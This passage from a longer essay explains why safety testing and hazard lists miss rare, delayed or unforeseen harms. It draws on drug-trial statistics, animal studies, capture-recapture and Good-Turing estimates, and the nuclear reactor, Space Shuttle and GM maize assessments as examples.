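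The prediction fails when two substances strengthen each other. *Quantifying Synergy* (Cedergreen, 2014) reviewed published experiments and found that 7 percent of 194 pesticide pairs, 3 percent of 21 metal pairs, and 26 percent of 136 pairs of antifoulants (chemicals that keep barnacles off ships) were at least twice as potent as predicted. If 7 percent of the 4,950 pairs behaved this way, that would be about 350 pairs, and nobody would know which ones. The true share at ordinary doses is probably lower, because researchers tend to study pairs they already suspect and because, according to *Mixture Toxicity in Human Health* (2026), most reports of such effects involve concentrations above those people normally encounter.

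Testers can also start with the mixtures that people encounter. Patel's group found that the levels of 38 PCBs, a family of industrial chemicals, were so closely correlated in Americans' blood that they amounted to only about 24 separate exposures. Patel warns that studying only common combinations will miss pairs of substances that rarely occur together but are harmful when they do.

### Rare harms

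A test on too few people can easily miss a rare harm. Suppose a harm strikes each person independently with probability *p*. The chance that one person escapes is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all *n* people in a trial escape is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean trial, statisticians usually set this chance at 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

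*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Under the rule of three, a trial in which none of 300 people suffers a harm excludes only rates above about 3 in 300, or 1 percent. Excluding a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 people without a single case. By the same rule, Weinberg's 1,000 reactors would have to run for 30,000 years without an accident. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from the new keyhole operations.

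Most new medicines reach the market after trials too small to reveal rare harms. *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval* (Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues, 2026) examined 498 medicines that the European Union approved between 2011 and 2023. Half of the ordinary medicines had been given to fewer than 1,787 people before approval. If 1,787 people take a medicine and none of them suffers a particular harm, that harm could still affect up to about one person in 600. The median for medicines against rare diseases was 333 people, which raises the limit to about one in 110. If a drug kills one user in 5,000, there is a 70 percent chance that it will kill no one in a trial of 1,787 people. If a million people then take the drug, it will kill about 200 of them.

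The limit of 3/*n* is an upper bound on the risk, not an estimate of it, and it leaves out everything known from other sources. If 30 people drink a glass of tap water and none of them dies, the rule still allows a death rate of up to 10 percent. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, therefore recommend combining the count with earlier knowledge, arguing that it is "better to be candid than conservative". This is good advice for tap water, but less is known in advance about a new kind of product, and people disagree about which older products it resembles.

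### Harms that look like ordinary illness

The rule of three works only if a tester would recognise a single case as caused by the product. Most illnesses have many causes, so some people in any trial fall ill for other reasons, and the tester has to compare a group that received the product with one that didn't.

Suppose each group has *n* people and on average a proportion *p* of them get the disease. By chance alone, the difference between the two groups typically varies by about √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference *d* at the usual 5 percent threshold, *d* must be about 2.8 times as large as this variation. Solving for *n* gives

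*n* ≈ 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

The table applies this formula to a product that causes one extra case per 100 or per 1,000 people. The first row is for a disease that nobody gets without the product. It uses the rule of three to give the number of people who must take the product for at least one case to be 95 percent likely. The other rows give the number needed in each of the two groups.

| Background rate of the disease | One extra case per 100 people | One extra case per 1,000 people |
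|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 percent | 2,400 | 170,000 |
| 10 percent | 15,000 | 1.4 million |
| 30 percent | 34,000 | 3.4 million |

If a product raised the share of people with a disease from 10 to 11 percent, it would make 10,000 more people ill in a city of a million, but a trial with 5,000 people in each group would probably not detect the increase. People are even less likely to notice it from everyday experience, because they have no comparison group. Fedoroff recounts that rapeseed oil was a popular cooking oil until nutritional experiments in the 1940s showed that erucic acid, one of its main fatty acids, was toxic.

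Halving the effect quadruples the size of the trial needed to detect it, because the formula divides by the square of the effect size, *d*. Results at high doses of radiation suggested that 150 millirems, about the yearly dose then considered acceptable for the public, would raise the mutation rate by half a percent. Weinberg calculated that checking this would take about 8 billion mice at the usual 95 percent confidence level, or 195 million at 60 percent.

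A small study that finds "no significant difference" may not rule out a large harm. In *Safe Dose?* (1974), Schneiderman, a statistician at the US National Cancer Institute, gave the example of retired asbestos workers with the lowest exposures. On a scale where 100 is the normal death rate, their death rate from lung cancer was 166.7, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 93 to 275. The interval includes 100, so a regulator could report no significant excess, but it also includes death rates well over twice the normal one.

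The history of rotavirus vaccines shows how much work it takes to test for even one harm that is already on the list. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants. In trials of RotaShield, the first American vaccine against it, a few infants developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next. According to *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception*, the excess was not statistically significant, but the manufacturer named the condition on the package insert and health officials watched for it. Less than a year after the vaccine was introduced, officials had received 15 reports of the condition and suspended the vaccine's use. Later studies estimated the risk at about one extra case per 10,000 infants.

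Merck was then developing a rival vaccine. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008), written mostly by Merck employees, describes the trial that followed, in which about 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites received either the vaccine or a placebo. The condition is so rare that the researchers expected only about eight cases among the first 60,000 infants if the vaccine was harmless. With so few cases, they could not rule out a small increase in risk. They decided to accept the vaccine if the results excluded a more than tenfold increase, and four cases in each group would have been enough to do that. They also set rules for stopping early, which in simulations halted the trial 85 to 91 percent of the time if the new vaccine was as dangerous as RotaShield.

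The two groups had similar numbers of cases. *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* reports that after regulators licensed this vaccine and another, researchers found about one to six extra cases per 100,000 vaccinated infants in several countries, though not in sub-Saharan Africa. At that rate, the roughly 35,000 infants who received Merck's vaccine in the trial would have had at most two extra cases. The trial did rule out a risk as large as RotaShield's, as its designers intended. Rotavirus was killing about 215,000 young children a year, so the smaller risk found later was no reason to give up the vaccines.

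### Late harms and unusual people

A two-year-old rat is roughly as old as a person of 60 to 65, and about 80 percent of human cancers occur after the age of 60. Huff, Jacobson and Davis (2008), in *The Limits of Two-Year Bioassay Exposure Regimens for Identifying Chemical Carcinogens*, therefore argue that the standard two-year study ends too early. Their example is cadmium, which produced no tumours in rats in a two-year study but caused lung tumours in a 31-month study, even though the rats in the longer study received it for about six months less. However, those rats inhaled the cadmium, while the rats in the shorter study ate it, so the extra time may not explain the difference. The paper's comparison of two sets of studies on the solvent toluene has the same problem, because they differed in the strain of rat and the route of exposure as well as in length.

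Longer studies are also harder to interpret, because old animals develop more tumours even without treatment. *Conflicting Views on Chemical Carcinogenesis Arising from the Design and Evaluation* gives the example of the F344 rat, a common laboratory strain in which testicular tumours are so frequent that it is difficult to detect any caused by a chemical.

Harm can also begin before birth. Huff and colleagues count only seven studies with exposure before or around birth among some 600 two-year studies by the US National Toxicology Program. FDA's *Redbook 2000* recommends such exposure when companies test the food ingredients of highest concern. Testing this way doesn't always reveal a danger. Rats given the preservative TBHQ from conception until nearly 30 months of age had no more tumours than usual, and fewer in the mammary glands.

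A trial that finds no harm also provides much less reassurance for unusual people than for average ones. Suppose a trial enrols 3,000 people, and 30 of them have a rare variant of a liver enzyme. If nobody is harmed, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk at one in 1,000 for people in general but one in ten for people with the variant. Testers who don't know that the variant matters won't calculate the second figure. Toxicologists try to protect such people by setting limits well below the dose that harmed no animals. *Can Estragole in Fennel Seed Decoctions Really Be Considered a Danger* describes the traditional margin as a factor of 100, which includes a factor of ten for sensitive individuals. A tenfold margin helps someone who is five times as sensitive as average, but it may do nothing for a person with a severe allergy, who can react to a trace.

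### From animals to people

If none of 50 rats develops a tumour, the rule of three excludes only tumour rates above about 6 percent, and a chemical that gave cancer to 6 percent of the population would be a catastrophe. Toxicologists make up for the small number of animals by giving them very large doses. To estimate the risk to people from much smaller doses, they must then assume how risk falls with dose. Schneiderman describes three standard mathematical models that give nearly identical results over a 256-fold range of doses but diverge at the very low doses most people receive. In one model, a single event in a cell can start a cancer, so at low doses the risk falls only in proportion to the dose, while in the other two it falls faster. Schneiderman saw no way to choose between the models at very low doses and was convinced that none of them was right there, least of all for a population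 as varied as humans.

Species also differ in ways that no adjustment of dose can correct. Tests on laboratory fish gave little warning about the tyre chemical that kills coho salmon. Another contributor to the journal issue in which Schneiderman wrote recalled that an elephant convulsed and died after researchers gave it LSD at a dose per kilogram taken from work on cats.

Huff and colleagues defend animal tests by pointing out that every known human carcinogen adequately tested in animals also causes cancer in them, and that scientists first identified nearly a third of human carcinogens through animal tests. This is a good record, but it includes only chemicals already known to cause cancer in people. A chemical that harmed people but not laboratory animals would be hard to discover, so it would probably be missing from the record.

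### Testing for outcomes instead of causes

A test can detect a harm without identifying its cause, so testing is less hopeless than the argument so far suggests. The FAIR Institute, an industry body that promotes a method of estimating business losses, makes this point about computer failures. A database can fail for limitless reasons, including some that nobody has imagined, but the company mainly cares that it has failed. Toxicologists can reason the same way. Poisons work in countless ways, but most serious ones eventually kill an animal, slow its growth, damage an organ or stop it from breeding. A laboratory that measures these few endpoints can therefore detect a poison without knowing how it works.

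If someone had fed a few vultures meat from cattle treated with diclofenac, the birds would have died within days, and the tester would have seen the harm without having to suspect kidney damage beforehand. Broad endpoints such as death are good at catching harms that are severe, quick and frequent in the animals tested. But the tester would still have had to think of testing vultures. A study of outcomes replaces the list of possible causes with shorter lists of subjects, durations and measurements, and each of these lists can have gaps.

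Animal tests can miss some harms because a rat cannot report a headache, and its liver weight does not show whether a chemical makes children slower to read. Other harms do not appear in the individual who was exposed. Doctors once gave the synthetic hormone diethylstilbestrol to pregnant women, and some of the women's daughters later developed a vaginal cancer. Checking the mothers' weight and organs would not have revealed this harm. Doctors noticed the connection after only a handful of cases because this cancer was almost unknown in young women.

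A broad endpoint, such as total deaths, also has a high background rate, since it includes harm from every other cause. Suppose a product kills one person in 1,000 through a disease that nobody otherwise gets. A tester who looks for that disease will probably see a case among 3,000 people. A tester who counts only total deaths, in a population where 1 percent die during the study, needs about 170,000 people in each group to detect the same harm. Broad endpoints therefore catch unforeseen harms only when those harms are large. Normal variation can hide changes in measured quantities too. *Variability of control data and relevance of observed group differences*, an analysis of feeding studies with modified maize, found that rat studies with ten animals of each sex per group, housed two to a cage, have only a 50 percent chance of detecting a change of one standard deviation, a measure of the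 normal spread between animals.

The FAIR Institute suggests that analysts can account for unimagined causes by copying a known failure and giving it a very low frequency. This may remind a company to prepare for an outage whatever its cause, but the analyst has no evidence for the frequency, which could be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

### False alarms and missed harms

A laboratory can cover more outcomes by measuring more things, such as the weight of every organ, dozens of substances in the blood, and tumours at every site. But with each added measurement, a difference is more likely to appear by chance. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a harmless product will appear to have an effect in 5 percent of comparisons. With 100 independent comparisons, there will be five false positives on average, and the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent.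 In practice many measurements are related, so a rat with a heavy liver often has unusual liver enzymes too. The average is still five, but the false positives tend to cluster, which can make them look like a real pattern of disease.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, here from 5 percent to 0.05 percent. This makes false alarms rare but makes real harms easier to miss. A study with an 80 percent chance of detecting a particular harm at the ordinary threshold has only about a 25 percent chance at the corrected one. Patel describes a milder correction, which limits the expected share of findings that are false, and recommends checking any finding in a second, independent set of data. If a laboratory repeats the study and looks only at the endpoints that stood out the first time, five false positives fall to an average of 0.25.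 But the chance of detecting a real harm also falls, from 80 to 64 percent, because both studies must detect it.

Scientists can also use biological judgement. FDA's *Redbook 2000* cautions that a statistically significant result does not always have biological significance. A change that grows with the dose, appears in both sexes and fits with damage visible under the microscope is more convincing than an isolated one. But this judgement favours mechanisms that scientists already understand, so they may dismiss the first sign of one they don't.

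For drug studies in rats and mice, American regulators have tried to balance false alarms against missed carcinogens. For comparisons between a treated group and an untreated one, their 2001 draft guideline sets a significance threshold of 5 percent for rare tumours and 1 percent for common ones, because common tumours produce more differences by chance. With these rules and similar ones for trends across doses, about 10 percent of harmless drugs would still raise a false alarm. Some people have proposed counting a tumour only if the comparison and the trend are both significant, but simulations showed that the studies would then miss many more real carcinogens.

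A laboratory can reduce both false positives and missed harms by using more animals. It would need about 2.4 times as many to apply the Bonferroni correction to 100 endpoints and still have an 80 percent chance of detecting a given harm.

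## How much do hazard lists miss, and can the missing part be estimated?

Nobody can tell how much is missing from a hazard list just by reading it. But if a second team lists the hazards of the same system without seeing the first team's work, each list will show some of what the other left out. The overlap between the lists also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams missed.

### Two contractors and one machine

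*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) describes what independent safety auditors found when they compared the hazard lists of two contractors competing to supply Britain's Ministry of Defence with the same equipment for a mobile land platform. The contractors worked from the same requirements and under the same safety standard. Both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects, and they spent almost the same time on three early safety tasks, 344 and 350 hours.

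Halfway through the competition, the first contractor had listed 45 hazards and the second 33. Only 22 were on both lists, so together they had found 56 different hazards. One had missed excessive vibration and the other inadequate ventilation, both of which seem obvious once mentioned.

To estimate how many hazards neither contractor had found, Caseley and colleagues used capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose a biologist nets 20 fish in a lake, tags them and puts them back. A later catch of 30 fish includes 15 with tags. Since half the catch has tags, the 20 tagged fish are probably about half of all the fish in the lake, which makes 40. With hazards, the first list corresponds to the tagged fish and the second list to the later catch. If the lists contain *N*₁ and *N*₂ hazards and have *N*₁₂ in common, then

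estimated total = *N*₁ × *N*₂ / *N*₁₂

The halfway lists give an estimated total of 45 × 33 / 22 = 67.5 hazards. The contractors had found 56 between them, so 11 or 12 were probably missing from both lists. By the end of the competition the lists had 40 and 41 hazards, with 35 in common, which gives 40 × 41 / 35, or about 47. The contractors had then found 46 between them, so by this estimate about one was still missing.

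Some of this improvement was probably real, but a different auditor made the second comparison, and matching hazards requires judgement. One contractor wrote "exposure to excessive noise", which suggests damage to the operator's hearing. The other wrote "high audible noise level", which could also mean that the enemy might hear the machine. The entry "human error" on one list corresponded to three entries on the other. If the first auditor had accepted five more pairs as matches, the halfway estimate would have dropped from 67.5 to 55. The two designs also differed, so some hazards appeared on only one list because only one machine had them.

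Of the 35 hazards that both contractors had found by the end, they gave the same severity rating to 23. In two cases, one contractor's rating was "negligible" and the other's was "catastrophic". Differences in design explained most of the disagreements. For example, one contractor used more toxic materials.

### Why the estimate is usually too low

The capture-recapture formula works if a hazard on the first list is no more likely than any other hazard to be on the second. This is rarely true, because some hazards are easier to find than others. Caseley and colleagues give the example of a first list of 30 hazards and a second list of 20, all of which are also on the first. The formula gives a total of 30, which would mean the first team found everything. But the second team may have made only a cursory search and found the easy hazards, which the first team was bound to find too.

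A larger example shows how big the error can be. Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which 50 are easy to find and 50 are hard. Two teams work separately, and each finds 80 percent of the easy hazards and 10 percent of the hard ones. Each list has 40 easy hazards and 5 hard ones, or 45 in all. On average the lists share 32 easy hazards and half a hard one. The formula gives an estimated total of 45 × 45 / 32.5, or about 62. The teams have found 57 or 58 different hazards, so they would conclude that about five remain. More than 40 actually remain, nearly all of them hard to find.

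The same reasoning works for any mixture of hazards. If a particular hazard has a chance *p* of being on the first list and *q* of being on the second, and there are *N* hazards in all, the formula gives approximately

*N* × (average of *p*) × (average of *q*) / (average of *pq*)

The estimate is less than *N* whenever the hazards that are easy for one team to find also tend to be easy for the other. This is usually the case when the teams have similar training, checklists and accident reports. But if one team consists of electricians and the other of chemists, their lists may have so little in common that the estimate is too high.

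Hazards that neither team could have thought of don't affect the estimate, however many there are, because they appear on neither list.

Another way to check a list is to compare it with accident reports. Caseley and colleagues describe experiments by a safety researcher, Suokas, in which HAZOP identified 71 percent of the hazards recorded in such reports. In one case, analysts missed over 40 percent of the hazards in one part of a system. In another, the most experienced analyst found the fewest. Caseley and colleagues suggest, based partly on their own estimate from the end of the competition, that finding about 85 percent of hazards early in a project may be reasonable. The accident comparison gives a lower figure, as one would expect if capture-recapture overstates how complete lists are, although the two figures come from different systems. Accident reports are incomplete too, because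 a hazard can exist for a machine's whole life without causing an accident.

### Two workshops at one clinic

Hospitals have tried similar comparisons. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) studied a London service whose pharmacists have to test patients' blood regularly and adjust their doses of warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting.

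The researchers held two workshops on the same day, with the same leaders but different participants. Each group had three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer, and worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks. The first group used SWIFT (structured what-if technique), a quick method in which the leaders asked questions at each step, such as what would happen if nobody obtained the list of patients. The second group used HFMEA, a more detailed method in which participants work out how each step could fail and rate how likely and how serious each failure would be. The first workshop lasted two hours and the second six, including lunch.

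The first group identified 61 risks and the second 72. The table shows how many of each group's risks the other group also found. The two match counts differ slightly because one entry on one list sometimes corresponded to two on the other.

| | Quick method | Detailed method |
|---|---|---|
| Risks identified | 61 | 72 |
| Also found by the other group | 17 | 16 |
| Partly found by the other group | 11 | 14 |
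| Not found by the other group | 33 | 42 |

The two groups agreed no better on the serious risks. The second group gave 12 risks the highest rating and decided to analyse them further. The first group had fully identified none of the 12 and had missed seven altogether, including recording the wrong dose and failing to make sure that a patient understood a new dose. Potts and colleagues cite an earlier study of a related method in which two groups also identified few of the same risks.

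Potts and colleagues counted each partial match as half a match and estimated that the clinic had about 190 risks in all. The two groups had found roughly 110 of them, leaving about 80 that neither had found.

This estimate could be too high or too low. It would be too high if the researchers had counted different descriptions of the same risk as separate risks, and the two who compared the lists at first agreed only moderately about which entries matched. But there is better evidence that it was too low, because both groups overlooked some of the same risks. Their diagram covered only tasks that the clinic controlled, and neither group paid much attention to risks that arise when patients move between services, such as the clinic and a family doctor. Earlier investigations of incidents at the clinic had found that these risks were the most serious. Neither group mentioned hygiene or needle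 injuries, although the clinic takes blood samples. The second group discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it did not fit the method, so it was not on the final list.

The total also depends on how finely people divide up risks. The second group listed "incorrect documentation" and "incomplete documentation" separately, and a more meticulous group could have split them further. The figure of 190 is therefore harder to interpret than the finding that each group missed more than half of the other's risks.

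### Why people do not notice the gaps

Nine of the ten participants at the clinic thought that their workshop had identified the most serious hazards. An experiment from 1978 suggests why people can feel so confident when they look at an incomplete list. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe showing college students a fault tree for a car that would not start. A fault tree is a diagram that divides a failure into its possible causes. One group saw the full version, which had six main branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh called "all other problems". Two other groups saw versions with three of the main branches removed.

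All the students read that the main categories probably did not cover every possibility. They then estimated how many out of every 100 starting failures belonged under each branch. The table gives their average answers, in percent. The last row shows what "all other problems" would have been if the students had moved the missing branches' whole share into it.

| Cause | Full tree | Starting system, ignition and mischief removed | Battery, fuel and engine removed |
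|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
| Correct value for "all other problems" | 7.8 | 46.8 | 61.1 |

Removing the branches for the starting system, ignition and mischief should have added 39 percentage points to "all other problems". The students added about 6 and divided the rest among the branches they could still see. Students who saw the other shortened tree did somewhat better, adding about 15 of the 53 points they should have. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start.

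The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Those who saw the first shortened tree assigned 21.5 percent to "all other problems", when the correct figure, based on the answers of mechanics who saw the full tree, was 44.1 percent. Slovic and colleagues conclude that the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people. This seems a little harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41 percent of the missing share into "all other problems", compared with 16 percent for the students who saw the same tree. But only 29 mechanics took part, and they still overlooked more than half of what was missing.

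The missing branches were all known causes of failure. Everyone in the experiment could have thought of the ignition system, for example, without new research, but seeing a tidy diagram seems to have discouraged them from doing so. They would probably also have underestimated causes they had never heard of.

Psychologists disagree about why this happens. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. One is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Another is ambiguity: someone who can't find a branch for a corroded starter cable may reasonably put it under "battery". The third is credibility: people may assume that whoever drew the diagram included all the main causes. Only the first involves a failure of memory or imagination. Trusting the diagram is sensible in everyday life, but it is risky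 for a regulator reading a manufacturer's hazard list.

In *Risk*, a later guide to public controversies, Fischhoff points out that patients could ask their doctors about unmentioned side effects, and people living near a proposed plant could ask whether its risk assessment covers sabotage. People rarely ask such questions, so a company or an official can make a danger look smaller for a time by leaving things out. If people later discover that the omission was deliberate, they may stop believing anything from that source.

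Experts also tend to be too sure of their numbers. Slovic and colleagues describe a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could be built before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range that was supposed to have a 50 percent chance of including the true height, but none of the seven ranges included it.

### Comparing predictions with accidents

Counting missing hazards doesn't measure how much risk is missing, because a sticking door counts as much as an exploding tank. Analysts can estimate the missing risk by comparing the risk they calculated with the accidents that happened.

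The Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power. It estimated that an American reactor had a one in 20,000 chance of a core meltdown per year of operation. A committee that reviewed the study in 1978 was "certain that the error bands are understated" but could not say by how much.

Benjamin and colleagues compare the predicted rate of core-melt accidents with the actual rate. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three such accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. This is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate. They count Fukushima once, although more than one core melted there, because a single event started all the meltdowns.

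Three accidents are a small sample. If the predicted rate had been right, we would expect 0.75 accidents on average, and the chance of three or more would have been about 4 percent. Two of the three happened outside the United States, and the Chernobyl reactor had a very different design from American ones. Benjamin and colleagues note that the first two accidents came within about 4,000 reactor-years, ten times the predicted rate. But any calculation that stops soon after an accident will make the rate look high.

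The causes are more informative than the total. At Three Mile Island, operators misread the situation partly because the control room lacked adequate instruments, a problem the Reactor Safety Study had not taken into account. At Chernobyl, operators took dangerous actions that risk analysts did not yet include in their calculations. Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a known risk, and they admit that some people would call it an underappreciated one. Without the other two accidents, the rate is about one in 15,000, close to the prediction. So the study may have been roughly right about the hazards it included, even though its total was much too low. This reading is plausible, but one remaining accident is too few to confirm it.

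#### The Space Shuttle

For the Space Shuttle, Benjamin and colleagues had a more detailed model but had to rely more on reconstruction. NASA's last Shuttle risk model included what engineers had learned from both disasters, and other analysts had used it to estimate, in hindsight, how dangerous each earlier flight had been. They put the chance of losing the crew on the first flight, in 1981, at about one in 12.

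Benjamin and colleagues then removed the lessons of the two disasters from the model to estimate what a detailed assessment would have found at the time. Just before the 25th flight, Challenger's last, the actual risk was about five times this estimate. Before the 87th flight, it was about three times the estimate.

These ratios depend on a guess about what earlier analysts would have thought. Benjamin and colleagues gave booster failures and debris strikes the low probabilities from the latest assessment, which came after NASA had made changes to reduce those hazards. An analyst who studied the records carefully in 1985 might have chosen higher figures, as the 1983 estimate of one in 35 suggests.

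The factor of five doesn't measure how many hazards NASA had failed to list, because both disasters came from known but underappreciated risks. Much of the Shuttle's technology was mature, and Benjamin and colleagues think earlier rockets and extensive testing had revealed most of the unknown hazards before the first flight.

#### Early launches

Rockets fail most often when they are new. Benjamin and colleagues collected the records of 19 launch systems from 1957 to 1999. Fifteen of these systems had flown at least five times, and 28 percent of their first five launches failed (21 of 75). Across all 19 systems, about 7 percent of launches failed (251 of 3,665).

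The systems differed widely. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the early risk of the Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, built under extreme time pressure, was about ten times the risk from known causes alone. The ratio was about three for the American Atlas and about one for Delta, another American rocket, which means Delta had almost no hidden risk. Delta's designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, and replaced the parts that proved unreliable. Most of the unexpected problems had already appeared in Thor, which failed in five of its first ten launches.

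For the rockets studied most closely, the total risk halved about every 40 flights, because engineers tried to fix each cause of failure as soon as they discovered it. But most of these rockets had no probabilistic risk assessment, so their early failures cannot be compared with a prediction. Technology also improves during a programme. The difference between 28 and 7 percent therefore reflects early problems of all kinds, only some of which came from unlisted hazards.

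Benjamin and colleagues conclude that unknown and underappreciated risks together are about one to ten times as large as the known risk. They consider a factor of four typical for complex systems with little or no operating experience, and use such ratios to recommend safety margins. Most of their data come from space programmes. Rocket explosions are unusually easy to count and trace to their source, so the same ratio may not apply to a drug or a food whose harms look like ordinary illness.

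### The chance that the next incident is something new

When a system has been running long enough to have a record of incidents, the record itself contains information about what has not happened yet. In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published a way to use it, and he credited Alan Turing with the idea. The method estimates the missing mass, which is the total probability of all the kinds of event that nobody has observed so far. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, gives the formula:

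estimated missing mass = number of kinds seen exactly once / number of events

Suppose a chemical plant has recorded 200 incidents. Some kinds, such as a leaking valve, appear dozens of times, while 12 kinds appear exactly once. The formula gives 12/200, or about a 6 percent chance that the next incident will be of a kind the plant has never had.

Hsu uses a thought experiment to explain how kinds of incident already seen can provide evidence about kinds not yet seen. Any of the 200 incidents in the record can be treated as though it came after the other 199. It would have been a surprise only if its kind appears just once in the record. This is true of 12 of the 200 incidents, so if the future resembles the past, about 6 percent of new incidents should be of kinds not yet seen.

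The algebra is short. Suppose each incident is of kind *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, independently of the others. The chance that *n* incidents include none of kind *i*, and that the next one is of that kind, is *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected missing mass:

∑ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ

The chance that kind *i* appears exactly once among *n* incidents is *np*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding these up gives the expected number of kinds seen once, and dividing by *n* gives

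∑ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The second expression is the same as the first, but with *n* − 1 in place of *n*. On average, the formula therefore gives the missing mass as it was one incident earlier, a difference that hardly matters after 200 incidents.

This method doesn't require knowing how many unseen kinds of incident there are or being able to describe any of them. It therefore partly answers Wortman and Kee, who argued that nobody can calculate the probability of an undiscovered kind of failure. Analysts can estimate from data the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind, as long as the plant keeps producing incidents in the same way. Wortman and Kee would probably question whether a reactor meets that condition.

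The estimate is approximate even under good conditions. By chance alone, the plant could easily have had 8 or 16 kinds of incident seen once instead of 12, which would have given an estimate of 4 or 8 percent. The estimate also depends on how the safety manager classifies incidents. If the manager classified every incident as either "equipment" or "people", no kind would appear just once and the estimate would be zero. If the manager distinguished incidents by the exact valve and the hour of the day, nearly every one would be unique and the estimate would be close to 100 percent. A manager should therefore choose the categories before counting, and group together incidents that call for the same remedy.

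Neither Good-Turing nor capture-recapture can identify which hazards are missing. The plant's manager cannot tell from the 6 percent whether the next new incident will be a fire, a flood or a poisoning. When the competition between the two defence contractors ended, the ministry told the winner about some hazards it might have missed, which the ministry knew about because the loser had listed them. The formula could only suggest whether further searching was likely to be worthwhile.

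### When the Good-Turing estimate fails

#### The process changes

The Good-Turing method assumes that the next incident comes from the same process as the earlier ones. A design change can make old records misleading, even when it is meant as an improvement. In the late 1990s, a federal directive led NASA to stop using Freon to apply foam to the Shuttle's fuel tank. Far more debris then struck the orbiter, and the total risk of losing the crew rose by about 80 percent, according to Benjamin and colleagues. No one could have predicted this from the records of earlier flights, just as no one could have predicted the buckling at South Texas from decades of records on older fuel assemblies.

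Incidents also need to be independent. If one delivery of faulty valves causes 30 leaks in a week, those leaks provide less information than 30 leaks with unrelated causes would.

#### There are too few events

The three reactor accidents that Benjamin and colleagues discuss had different causes. If each counts as its own kind, the formula gives 3/3, a 100 percent chance that the next core melt will be of a new kind. If Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both count as operator error, the estimate drops to 1/3, but three events are too few to support either number.

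For a product with no recorded incidents, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Regulators usually face this situation when deciding whether to approve something new. They could use records from similar products, but would have to judge how similar those products are. Delta and Atlas had very different early records even though both were American rockets of about the same age.

#### A rare catastrophe causes most of the harm

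The missing mass measures how often new kinds of incident will occur, not how much damage they will do. Suppose the plant's ordinary incidents cost an average of $10,000 each, while one incident in 10,000 is an explosion that costs $1 billion. Explosions then add $100,000 to the average cost of an incident, ten times as much as all other incidents together. But the first 200 incidents have only a 2 percent chance of including an explosion, and if they don't include one, explosions add only 0.01 percentage points to the missing mass.

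The manager could therefore reduce the missing mass from 6 percent to almost nothing by recording thousands of minor incidents, and still have no evidence about the explosion. Collecting more data of the same sort is a good way to learn about common problems. But by the rule of three from drug trials, ruling out a catastrophe at a rate of one in 10,000 incidents would take about 30,000 incidents without one.

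#### Nobody records the harm

An incident enters the record only if somebody notices it and connects it with the product. A vet who kept perfect notes on cattle treated with diclofenac could have sorted every bad reaction into kinds, counted the kinds seen only once, and estimated a very small missing mass. The notes would still have left out the vultures the drug killed, because nobody connected their deaths with a cattle drug.

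## How is genetically modified food checked for harms that nobody has named?

Regulators assessing a new genetically modified maize have no record of incidents with it, so they compare it with maize that people already eat. If the two are similar enough, the new maize should have few hazards that the old one lacks. Since the 1990s, scientists have argued about how similar the two must be, which properties to compare, and whether feeding the new maize to rats adds useful information.

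### The steps of an assessment

Much of this argument has been about NK603, a maize developed by the American company Monsanto. It contains a bacterial gene for an enzyme that lets the plant survive glyphosate, the active ingredient in the weedkiller Roundup, so farmers can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds.

A developer who wants approval for a genetically modified crop first describes the plant, the organism that supplied the gene, any toxins or allergens known in either, and how the DNA was inserted. *Regulation of Current and Future Genetically Engineered Crops*, a chapter of a 2016 report by the US National Academies, sets out this order, which follows an international guideline.

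The developer then examines the inserted DNA, counts the copies and reads the sequence on either side of each one. This can show that the insertion has interrupted one of the plant's own genes, or that the join has created a new stretch of DNA from which the cell might make an unintended protein. The developer can find such changes without having predicted them, but assessors judge how dangerous the protein might be mainly by comparing it with known toxins and allergens.

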